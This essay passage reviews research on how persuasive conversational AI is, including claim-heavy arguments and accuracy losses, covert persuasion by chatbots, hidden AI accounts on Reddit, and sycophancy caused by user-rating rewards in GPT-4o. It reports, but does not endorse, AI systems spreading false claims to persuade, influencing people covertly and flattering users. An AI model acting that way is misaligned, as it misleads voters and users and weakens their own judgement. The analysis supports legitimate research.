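Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied which features of a language model most affect how well it persuades. They asked 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Most participants then discussed the statement with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the average final rating of these participants and that of a control group who had no such conversation.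 A difference of 10 points could mean that everyone moved from 50 to 60, or that one person in five moved from 50 to 100 and the rest stayed at 50.

A conversation with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, shifted people's views by 3.6 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, which shifted them by about 7 points. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions, and had another AI model check the accuracy of the chatbots' claims.

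| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | +1.6 | Higher, among models with the same further training |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| Sending the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 points lower |
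| Further training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | 4.9 points higher |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. The two versions of GPT-4o, which were about the same size but differed in their later training, were 3.5 points apart.

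The method of choosing between draft replies closely resembles the campaign program imagined at the start, which kept whichever tax message won the most support. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A group with little money could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot without whatever safeguards the big developers put in theirs.

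Tailoring arguments to each person's profile made little difference here, though many people fear that AI will persuade this way. In some conversations the model was given the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions it was also given nine facts about them, such as their age and party. This added 0.4 points on average to an effect of about 8.5, and no method added more than 1. In an American experiment, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their interactive messages had no clear advantage either, which conflicts with the much larger British result. A chatbot without a profile still adapts to its listener to some extent, because it replies to whatever they say, so a profile may add little.

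The models also received one of eight instructions about how to argue, such as to tell stories or to present the issue in terms of the listener's moral values. Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, shifting people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which campaigners ask open questions and listen at length.

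### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation (its "claim density") to find out why the factual approach worked. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 when given other instructions. Claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models that their developers had already trained for conversation.

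Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but two models became less accurate when told to concentrate on facts. The newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent, and GPT-4.5 fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Newer models weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-4.5 made a larger share of inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older.

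The researchers also estimated that combining everything that made the AI more persuasive would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and would move those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Conversations of this kind contained about 22 claims, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained between five and six, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive version would therefore hear about 15 accurate claims instead of five, and six or seven inaccurate ones instead of one.

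The false claims weren't necessarily what persuaded people. Someone who has to give three reasons for a new bus lane can choose the best three, but someone who has to give 25 will soon be using reasons they are less sure of. David Rand, who worked on the study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth, and that bad facts come in when a model has to produce a great many. The data mostly support him. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

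### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than opinions about a famous politician. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each voter talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The chatbots had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts, and the voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

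In the American study, about 2,300 participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale of 0 to 100. Those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up about 3 points closer to Trump than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. In Canada and Poland, the corresponding gap was about 10 points. The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. Canadians who talked to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, were 8 points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the one supporting his Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre.

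The American effect may be smaller because most Americans had firmly made up their minds about Trump by 2024. Effects reached double digits in a related experiment on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, where voters probably had less settled opinions. Even the American effect is large for political persuasion. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than 1 percentage point. The AI moved a candidate's opponents more than supporters, partly because supporters had less room to move.

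In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence. Voters moved much less towards the chatbot's candidate:

| Candidate the chatbot supported | Average shift with facts (points) | Average shift without facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney, Canada | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 5.2 | 1.9 |
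| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 5.2 | 0.4 |

When the chatbot arguing for Nawrocki, the right-wing candidate in Poland, was told not to use facts, his own supporters moved about 3 points towards his opponent. Perhaps they found a case without evidence unconvincing. The instruction also ruled out reasoned argument, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of facts. The result still fits the British finding that people respond more to apparent evidence than to charm, and the earlier finding that an AI could no longer talk people out of conspiracy theories when it had to argue without facts.

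The pro-Trump chatbot's statements were less accurate than the pro-Harris chatbot's, scoring about 22 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. Chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate also scored lower in Canada, by about 5 points, and in Poland, by about 6. Both American chatbots made some poor claims. The pro-Trump one suggested, contrary to his record, that he might take a more nuanced approach to climate policy. The pro-Harris one praised the consistency of her positions, although she had changed several.

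An AI made by Perplexity scored the statements, and Lin and colleagues checked it for possible political bias in two ways. On a set of 207 news articles, its scores matched the average of three professional fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers matched one another. They also showed 80 of its verdicts on the chatbots' statements to about 800 people, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and the group's average opinion supported every verdict. The gap also appeared when 12 other models wrote opening replies for the two candidates.

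The reason for this difference in accuracy is less clear. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI exploits imbalances in what models "know". One candidate's record may also have given its chatbot more true material to use, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations. In Poland, the less accurate chatbot moved voters by the same amount as the more accurate one when both could use facts.

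### Against debaters and professional canvassers

Unlike the experiments above, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, published June 2026, revised November 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others professionally or competitively. It reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, prepared in advance, practised on real participants, and could win £1,000. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers told them to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025. Nobody told participants whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

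AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, or by 6.0 when the comparison includes only AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment. Its average effect was about 14 points. Of the people who initially opposed the position they heard about, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. No individual human did better than the AI's average.

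The researchers then gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The coached debaters still finished 4.1 points behind.

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters. This comparison tests one of the four senses in which an AI can be unconstrained, the absence of limits on speed and volume. At least in text, the AI's entire advantage over the best humans depended on the absence of those limits.

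The chat software may have slowed the humans more than a real campaign would. It stopped them from pasting in prepared text and from typing before their partner had replied. A campaigner with good prepared answers could probably have closed some of the gap. People may also be more persuasive face to face, or with friends who already trust them.

The third experiment recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations each. They moved people by 6.9 points, and AI moved people by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In the fourth, canvassers from the same British company competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the company had collected over £800,000. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser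 gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

That makes the AI's effect more than three times the canvassers'. The ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be between about 1.5 and 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of nearly 15 pence is well established. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves for the charity, since earlier work on political action had found this more effective than information-packed conversations. A method that works well on opinions may therefore need adjusting to work as well on behaviour. Giving away a few pence of unexpected money is also very different from making a monthly donation or voting.

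### Persuasion by volume

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI. A straight-line relationship with the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89). When they adjusted for the number of claims in individual conversations, they could no longer detect any difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Among the human persuaders, those who made more claims were also more persuasive.

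The researchers then counted only the accurate claims, and R² fell to 0.75. If inaccurate claims had contributed nothing, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. The prediction got worse, which suggests that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they rest on only 13 averages, and they are a poor guide to how any one person will respond. The experiments also didn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the restricted AI wrote less and replied more slowly too. But the restriction lowered participants' ratings in roughly the pattern one would expect if information mattered. Their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell by only 6 or 7.

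Participants could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making false claims. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

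This helps explain why the truth advantage that Jones and colleagues measured was small when people were unsure of their answers. It also weakens the hope that listeners will punish dishonest speakers. A listener who can't tell a conversation full of errors from an accurate one doesn't make exposure any more likely, so someone else has to check the claims.

### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants from all four experiments to answer the questions again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision, made about four and a half months after the first.

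The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and the true AI effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Earlier studies checked sooner and found that more of the effect remained. After a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 British experiments, and about a third remained in the American election study. A single conversation therefore seems to matter most if it happens shortly before someone votes or gives money. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

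In the conspiracy experiment, by contrast, beliefs hadn't recovered after two months. One possible reason is that people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration from all sides, which gradually undo the effect of any one conversation, whereas a conspiracy believer who has heard a good answer about the melting point of steel may never hear a good reply to it. The experiments also used different models and measures, so this is a guess.

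### Whether this is informing people

Hackenburg and colleagues think this kind of persuasion could leave citizens better informed, because an AI that persuades with information gives people far more of it than a canvasser would. Accuracy varied widely between models, but some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, so even an imperfect chatbot might improve on what people would otherwise hear. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin, one of the researchers, puts the general principle as a question: "Compared to what?" A mostly accurate chatbot leaves a voter better informed if it replaces a dishonest leaflet, but worse informed if it replaces a balanced briefing.

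In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford is also reassured that models persuade best with facts and evidence, since this means people still respond to reasons. But he describes a pessimistic possibility in which rival sides race to find facts that suit them and make some up when they run out. The British results give some support to both views, because the models that made the most factual claims also made the most false ones.

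Even a completely accurate chatbot of this kind would be an advocate, and a one-sided selection of true claims can mislead. Suppose a voter in the Canadian experiment is exactly undecided, but would lean somewhat towards Poilievre if she read everything relevant and had time to think. A 5-point push from Poilievre's chatbot would bring her closer to that considered view, while the same push from Carney's would take her further from it. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random. So if every chatbot moved its listeners the way it argued, about half the conversations must have taken people further from the view they would reach on reflection, and more than half if some voters already held that view. By Tarsney's test, those conversations would be deceptive or manipulative even if every sentence in them were true.

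If the voter had talked to both chatbots, she might well have been better informed afterward, as the judges in the debate experiments were. The argument that persuasion educates people is therefore much stronger when they hear several sides than when one campaign reaches them first.

Whether the influence is manipulation also depends on why making many claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. In both cases people are responding to what the claims say, as they should. But people may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. This shortcut is reasonable with human speakers, since few people could produce 37 points on demand for a weak position, but it is a poor one with AI, because the same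 model could produce 37 points for the other side just as quickly. A campaign that relied on this shortcut would be exploiting people's judgement, which is manipulation in the sense used here.

The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right. Nor does people's failure to notice false claims, because someone who reasons sensibly from an invented statistic is still using her judgement. If long, rapid messages had worked mainly by leaving people no time to think of objections, we might expect their effects to fade unusually fast. They didn't, since 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the humans'. But the remaining effects were small, so this is only weak evidence.

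The system that chose between draft replies is best described as built to produce bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, because it ranked replies by how far they would move the listener and gave no weight to whether they were true. It doesn't seem to have picked false claims because they were false, since false claims had no special persuasive power. A model used in this way can be right four times out of five and still produce bullshit, just as the politician's nine hundred dollars could have turned out to be correct.

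Developers can avoid this, because the British researchers' other training method, which had models imitate persuasive conversations, made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. Larger models were also more accurate when their later training was the same. Errors increased when someone asked the models for as much persuasive material as possible, so the errors come largely from the goal the models are given. Greater ability doesn't remove this problem as long as false claims persuade listeners as readily as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it. Those people can also decide which positions a model will argue for. If two rival campaigns use the same company's model, and it makes a full case for one tax plan but declines to argue for the other, the company may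 influence the election more than either campaign.

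## How much AI persuasion survives outside experiments

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot and ask for their opinions straight afterwards. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a campaign's message or ask the chatbot about something else. The experiments therefore measure how far an AI can shift the opinions of people who are already listening, but not how many people will listen.

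### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot, then one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. Kalla preregistered the experiment, which makes it harder to pick out a striking comparison after seeing the data.

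Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the 0.36 shift from one open conversation. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. If answers on a scale of 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 25 points, the covert chatbot would have moved people by less than 1 point and the open conversation by 9. On a question with two answers, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

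*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which models from four companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. Such experiments can detect AI persuasion when people take part in a political conversation, but a chatbot can't force its users into one. Kalla therefore concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

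The small covert effect could mean that covert argument is weak, or that people rarely encountered it. The chatbot argued only when the topic arose, and many people may never discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If one participant in ten did, an effect of 0.34 on those people and none on the others would give an average of 0.034, and covert argument would be about as powerful as the open conversation. If everyone had discussed the policy every week, the same average would mean that covert argument hardly works. The average is useful for judging the risk to elections, since real users also choose their own topics, but it may understate the effect of a biased chatbot on a person who asks it about politics.

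An effect this small is also hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial attitudes would narrow that margin. So the experiment is good evidence that the covert chatbot had much less effect than the open conversation, but the chatbot's true effect could be zero or a few times the estimate.

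Timing probably also favoured the open conversation, which came after the eight weeks, while an argument from the covert chatbot's first week had almost two months to fade. Secrecy may itself weaken an argument, because the fact-heavy approach that worked best in the laboratory is hard to hide. A chatbot can't add 25 facts about tariffs to an answer about mortgages without revealing its aim. A chatbot that raised politics unprompted might get more chances to persuade, but its users would also have more chances to notice. Kalla's study didn't test that approach, or influence on anything besides the one policy.

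### Why strangers are hard to persuade

Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, eight days before Kalla posted his paper, that persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue expert humans, so he thinks the effects should be visible, but he finds no evidence of them. The question interests him partly because persuasion is one of the few tasks without an automatic check where we can still compare test results with what happens in practice.

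His evidence is strong against the idea that AI has already transformed politics, but weaker against small effects, because nobody could isolate a 1-point shift caused by AI in an election that also depended on prices, wars and the candidates.

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, offers an explanation for the gap. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says it is harder to get someone's attention or shift a view they already hold. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* makes the same point about misinformation, which has no effect unless somebody sees it. It has to compete with entertainment and everything else people could read, and during elections voters already have more information than they can take in.

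*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) treats persuasion as requiring people both to receive a message and to accept it. Participants in its experiments had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, which made the first step easy, but a campaign has to pay to reach people. According to Simon, the paper estimates that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once that expense is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI messages already cost almost nothing to produce, so making them cheaper would barely lower the total. A more persuasive model would lower it more, because it would win over more of the people it reached.

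Another sceptical argument comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. Listeners who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit, so evolution favoured people who compare claims with what they already know, look for reasons, and ask whether the speaker has their interests at heart. On this view, propaganda works mainly when it tells people what they were already inclined to believe. *Risks from AI persuasion* also argues from evolution that brief contact with an untrusted person shouldn't easily change how people act in important matters.

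Experiments with chatbots give some support for this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the effect of telling people, before a conversation about British policy, that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. One version of the warning also showed them the chatbot's exact instructions. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive.

However, vigilance is a poor explanation for Kalla's result. People in the open conversation had the most reason to be on their guard, yet they changed their views by far the most. Scarce attention fits better, because people in the open conversation were certain to hear the argument. Under Mercier's theory, people can still change their minds when they hear good reasons. But participants in the comparison with expert humans could hardly tell accurate conversations from inaccurate ones, so vigilance didn't help them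 much in judging the facts.

People also form political views over years, with help from family, friends and the news, so a single message competes with many other influences. The AI that beat the expert humans had lost most of its advantage when researchers checked months later. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that generative AI didn't have the large effects people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. If repetition matters more than the strength of any one message, a campaign doesn't gain very much from one good conversation with a voter.

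### What campaigns and covert operators have done

Campaigns have started using AI to talk to voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes candidates in the American midterms whose chatbots texted with voters, recorded their concerns and sometimes tried to change their minds. One of these candidates was Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who wanted to restrict new data centres and called himself "personally pretty against AI".

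One firm's 3 million texts led to 35,000 conversations, about one for every 86 texts. If each text went to a different voter and every conversation had the same 21-point effect as Kalla's open conversation, the firm would have changed about 7,350 minds, or 0.25 per cent of the voters it contacted. That many votes can decide a close race, but these assumptions are generous. Many of the conversations may have been short, and an opinion about a policy is easier to change than a vote.

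CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that researchers had counted close to 300 AI-generated campaign advertisements by the last weekend before the vote. Spending on them exceeded $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024, and Republicans sponsored most of them. One showed James Talarico, a Democrat running in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon, and another video showed Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", but both men won.

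These results show that spending on AI is not a measure of its influence. The advertisements may still have had an effect, since both men might have won by more without them. Many of the scenes were too absurd to believe, so the campaign may be a poor test of subtler material.

American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had covertly tried to influence voters, though the efforts seemed small. The analysis firm Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they received came from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations fail because they never reach real people. Experts also warned that some operations may have gone undetected, and the successful ones would presumably be the hardest to find.

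Academics ran one of the best-documented covert campaigns. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers placed undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. They used invented identities and tailored their replies to each user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, inferred from old posts. Users and moderators learned of this only after the experiment ended. Reddit then banned the accounts, and the researchers' preprint was withdrawn from view.

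The episode shows that AI accounts can take part in a real forum for months without being exposed. But people go to r/ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts already had the attention that the China-linked ones lacked. Success there would be little evidence that AI can persuade people who have no interest in hearing such arguments.

### Assistants that people already consult

The sceptics' argument applies best to a stranger trying to reach a voter. An assistant that someone consults every day already has their attention, and often their trust. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that existing methods of persuasion are limited by how little time persuaders can spend with each person. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can build that kind of relationship with every voter. AI could have a large effect on opinion just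 by spending a lot of time with people, even if it were no more persuasive than a human.

People seem willing to keep talking with an AI that is trying to persuade them. In the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their basic payment, but they stayed for seven on average. They had signed up for a survey, though, so this doesn't show they would have started such a conversation on their own.

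Avoiding AI may also get harder. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI could influence a person's allies and social media as well as the person. Someone who never uses a chatbot may still read AI-written summaries or hear an AI's arguments from a colleague. Being able to leave a conversation with an AI therefore offers less protection.

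Advice can change behaviour even when the AI has no side to promote. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and gave some of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation with an AI assistant. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it hardly changed their understanding of economics. An adviser may influence what people do without changing their beliefs much, and Kalla's measure of attitudes wouldn't detect that. Because the researchers arranged these conversations, the result shows only how advice affects people who receive it.

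It is uncertain how many people seek political advice from AI. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study") describes a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly, 36 per cent of whom asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. After users explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. The participants knew they were in a study about chatbots, so probably fewer people ask for this kind of help outside it.

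The Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions in their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting contained an outright recommendation, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The results are preliminary, and the researchers didn't measure whether the answers affected anyone. Still, the slant would tend to confirm people's views, whereas Kalla's chatbot argued against them.

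Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. AI played the users, who responded in 15 different ways, such as venting or arguing. For comparison, the researchers told the models to be persuasive in some of the conversations. Of the 7,657 replies written without that instruction, 7,654 contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4 per cent of 372 popular human replies to the same questions.

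This finding is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers' list of techniques includes giving logical reasons. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 per cent of the models' replies and 22.6 per cent of the human ones, and the models' figure rose to 82 per cent where people had asked for a simple explanation. A chatbot that explains why the sky is blue is doing what its user wanted. Framing, which appeared in about a third of the models' replies, is more concerning because a user may not notice what it leaves out. In mental health conversations the models relied much more on encouragement. Human replies more often appealed to negative emotions or personal experience, and only humans made threats.

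Poungpeth and colleagues counted techniques without real users, so they could not measure whether beliefs changed. But their audit suggests a limit to Kalla's comparison. If ordinary chatbots already influence people, his unmodified chatbot did too, and his figure of 0.034 measures only what the covert instructions added.

Even a little extra persuasion could matter if one company applied it to all its users. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant, and half of them oppose a policy that its owner supports. If covert argument won over one opponent in 100, which is Kalla's estimate taken at face value, 500,000 people would change sides. Unlike rival campaigns, a hidden instruction in a popular assistant would push all its users the same way. The true effect may be zero, in which case a larger audience wouldn't help. The owner could find out more easily than anyone else, by trying two versions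 on a million users each and measuring their opinions. That test could detect an effect a tenth the size of Kalla's, and the owner could then keep whichever version worked.

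## Self-deception and the AI that agrees with its user

An assistant can leave people with false beliefs by agreeing with them, even if its owner has no agenda to promote. The risk is greatest when people ask about their own conduct, because they often badly want a particular answer.

Suppose Nadia didn't invite her brother Sam to her birthday party, and he is hurt. She tells a chatbot that Sam hates parties and that she wanted to spare him, and asks whether she was wrong. Her phone has two messages from Sam asking for the date. How a candid AI could help her depends on why she believes her own story, and researchers disagree about why people deceive themselves.

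### Why Nadia believes her own story

The philosopher Alfred Mele would say that Nadia may have handled the evidence badly because she wants to think well of herself. She remembers that Sam left last year's party early, and she doesn't scroll back to the messages about the date. On Mele's account, she deceives herself if her belief is false, her wish biases how she treats the evidence, this bias produces the belief, and her evidence points the other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such accounts revisionist because they drop at least one of the features that would make self-deception resemble lying to another person, such as the intention to deceive. Even a sincere effort to be fair may not prevent self-deception. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Departing from interpersonal models and related issues*, Edna tries to investigate impartially whether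 Ed is innocent, but because she wants him to be, she finds obscure evidence in his favour and overlooks more obvious evidence against him.

If Mele is right, a capable AI could read the whole exchange and show Nadia the messages she overlooked, which could help her a great deal. But Nadia decides what the AI sees. If she describes the quarrel in her own words, the AI gets only evidence she has already filtered. A good adviser could ask whether Sam had ever said he wanted to come, but she could still forget, or try another chatbot.

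In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argue that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others. People who deceive themselves, they say, avoid the cues that give away a conscious lie. Nadia will have to explain herself to Sam and their mother, and she will be more convincing if she believes she was sparing his feelings.

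This theory predicts that better lie detection could increase self-deception. Suppose Sam had a program that caught 90 per cent of deliberate lies from the speaker's voice. It would probably catch Nadia if she knew the truth, but it would pass her if she believed her false story, so sincere false belief would become more useful to her. A program that checked her story against the messages would expose it either way, so the prediction applies only to tools that detect insincerity. Evolution is far too slow for lie detectors to change human nature soon, but organisations could adapt faster, for example by choosing spokespeople who sincerely believe the company line.

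One objection to the theory is that people in laboratory experiments detect lies only slightly better than chance, so conscious liars may run little risk of being caught. A defender can reply that most of those experiments involve strangers with little at stake, whereas Sam has known Nadia all his life and can ask her questions.

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson apply a similar idea to motives. They argue that people often act for selfish or competitive reasons, and stay unaware of them so that they can sincerely give better-sounding ones. Perhaps Nadia left Sam out because he embarrasses her in front of friends she wants to impress. If an AI told her so, she would have to either lie about her reason or admit to snobbery. Her friends might not welcome this either, since they may use similar excuses. On this account, Nadia would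 prefer an AI that helped her state her kind reason well, though she might enjoy a candid analysis of Sam's motives.

An AI would also find hidden motives much harder to establish than overlooked facts. The messages show that Sam wanted to come, but not why Nadia left him out. A fluent model could invent a bad motive for almost anyone.

All these accounts may be partly right. Researchers could try to tell them apart by comparing beliefs people have to defend to others with beliefs they keep to themselves. If self-deception is only biased handling of evidence, candid advice should work about equally well on both. If self-deception serves social ends, people should resist the advice more when it concerns beliefs they have to defend. Experiments on flattering chatbots haven't made this comparison, but they show how people respond when an adviser takes their side.

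### How training rewards agreement

Chatbots are sycophantic partly because people like being agreed with. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide to the pitfalls of chatbots for individual users, cites evidence that people sometimes prefer sycophantic answers to truthful ones, and that the models developers train to predict people's preferences sometimes score sycophantic answers higher too. To discourage sycophancy as a rater, Nadia would have to give a low mark to the answer that comforted her.

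On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about a day.

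OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. Developers train a model to favour answers that score well on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

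Suppose a candid answer to Nadia scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If clicks make up a fifth of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though nobody had asked for it and the main signal still scored the candid answer higher.

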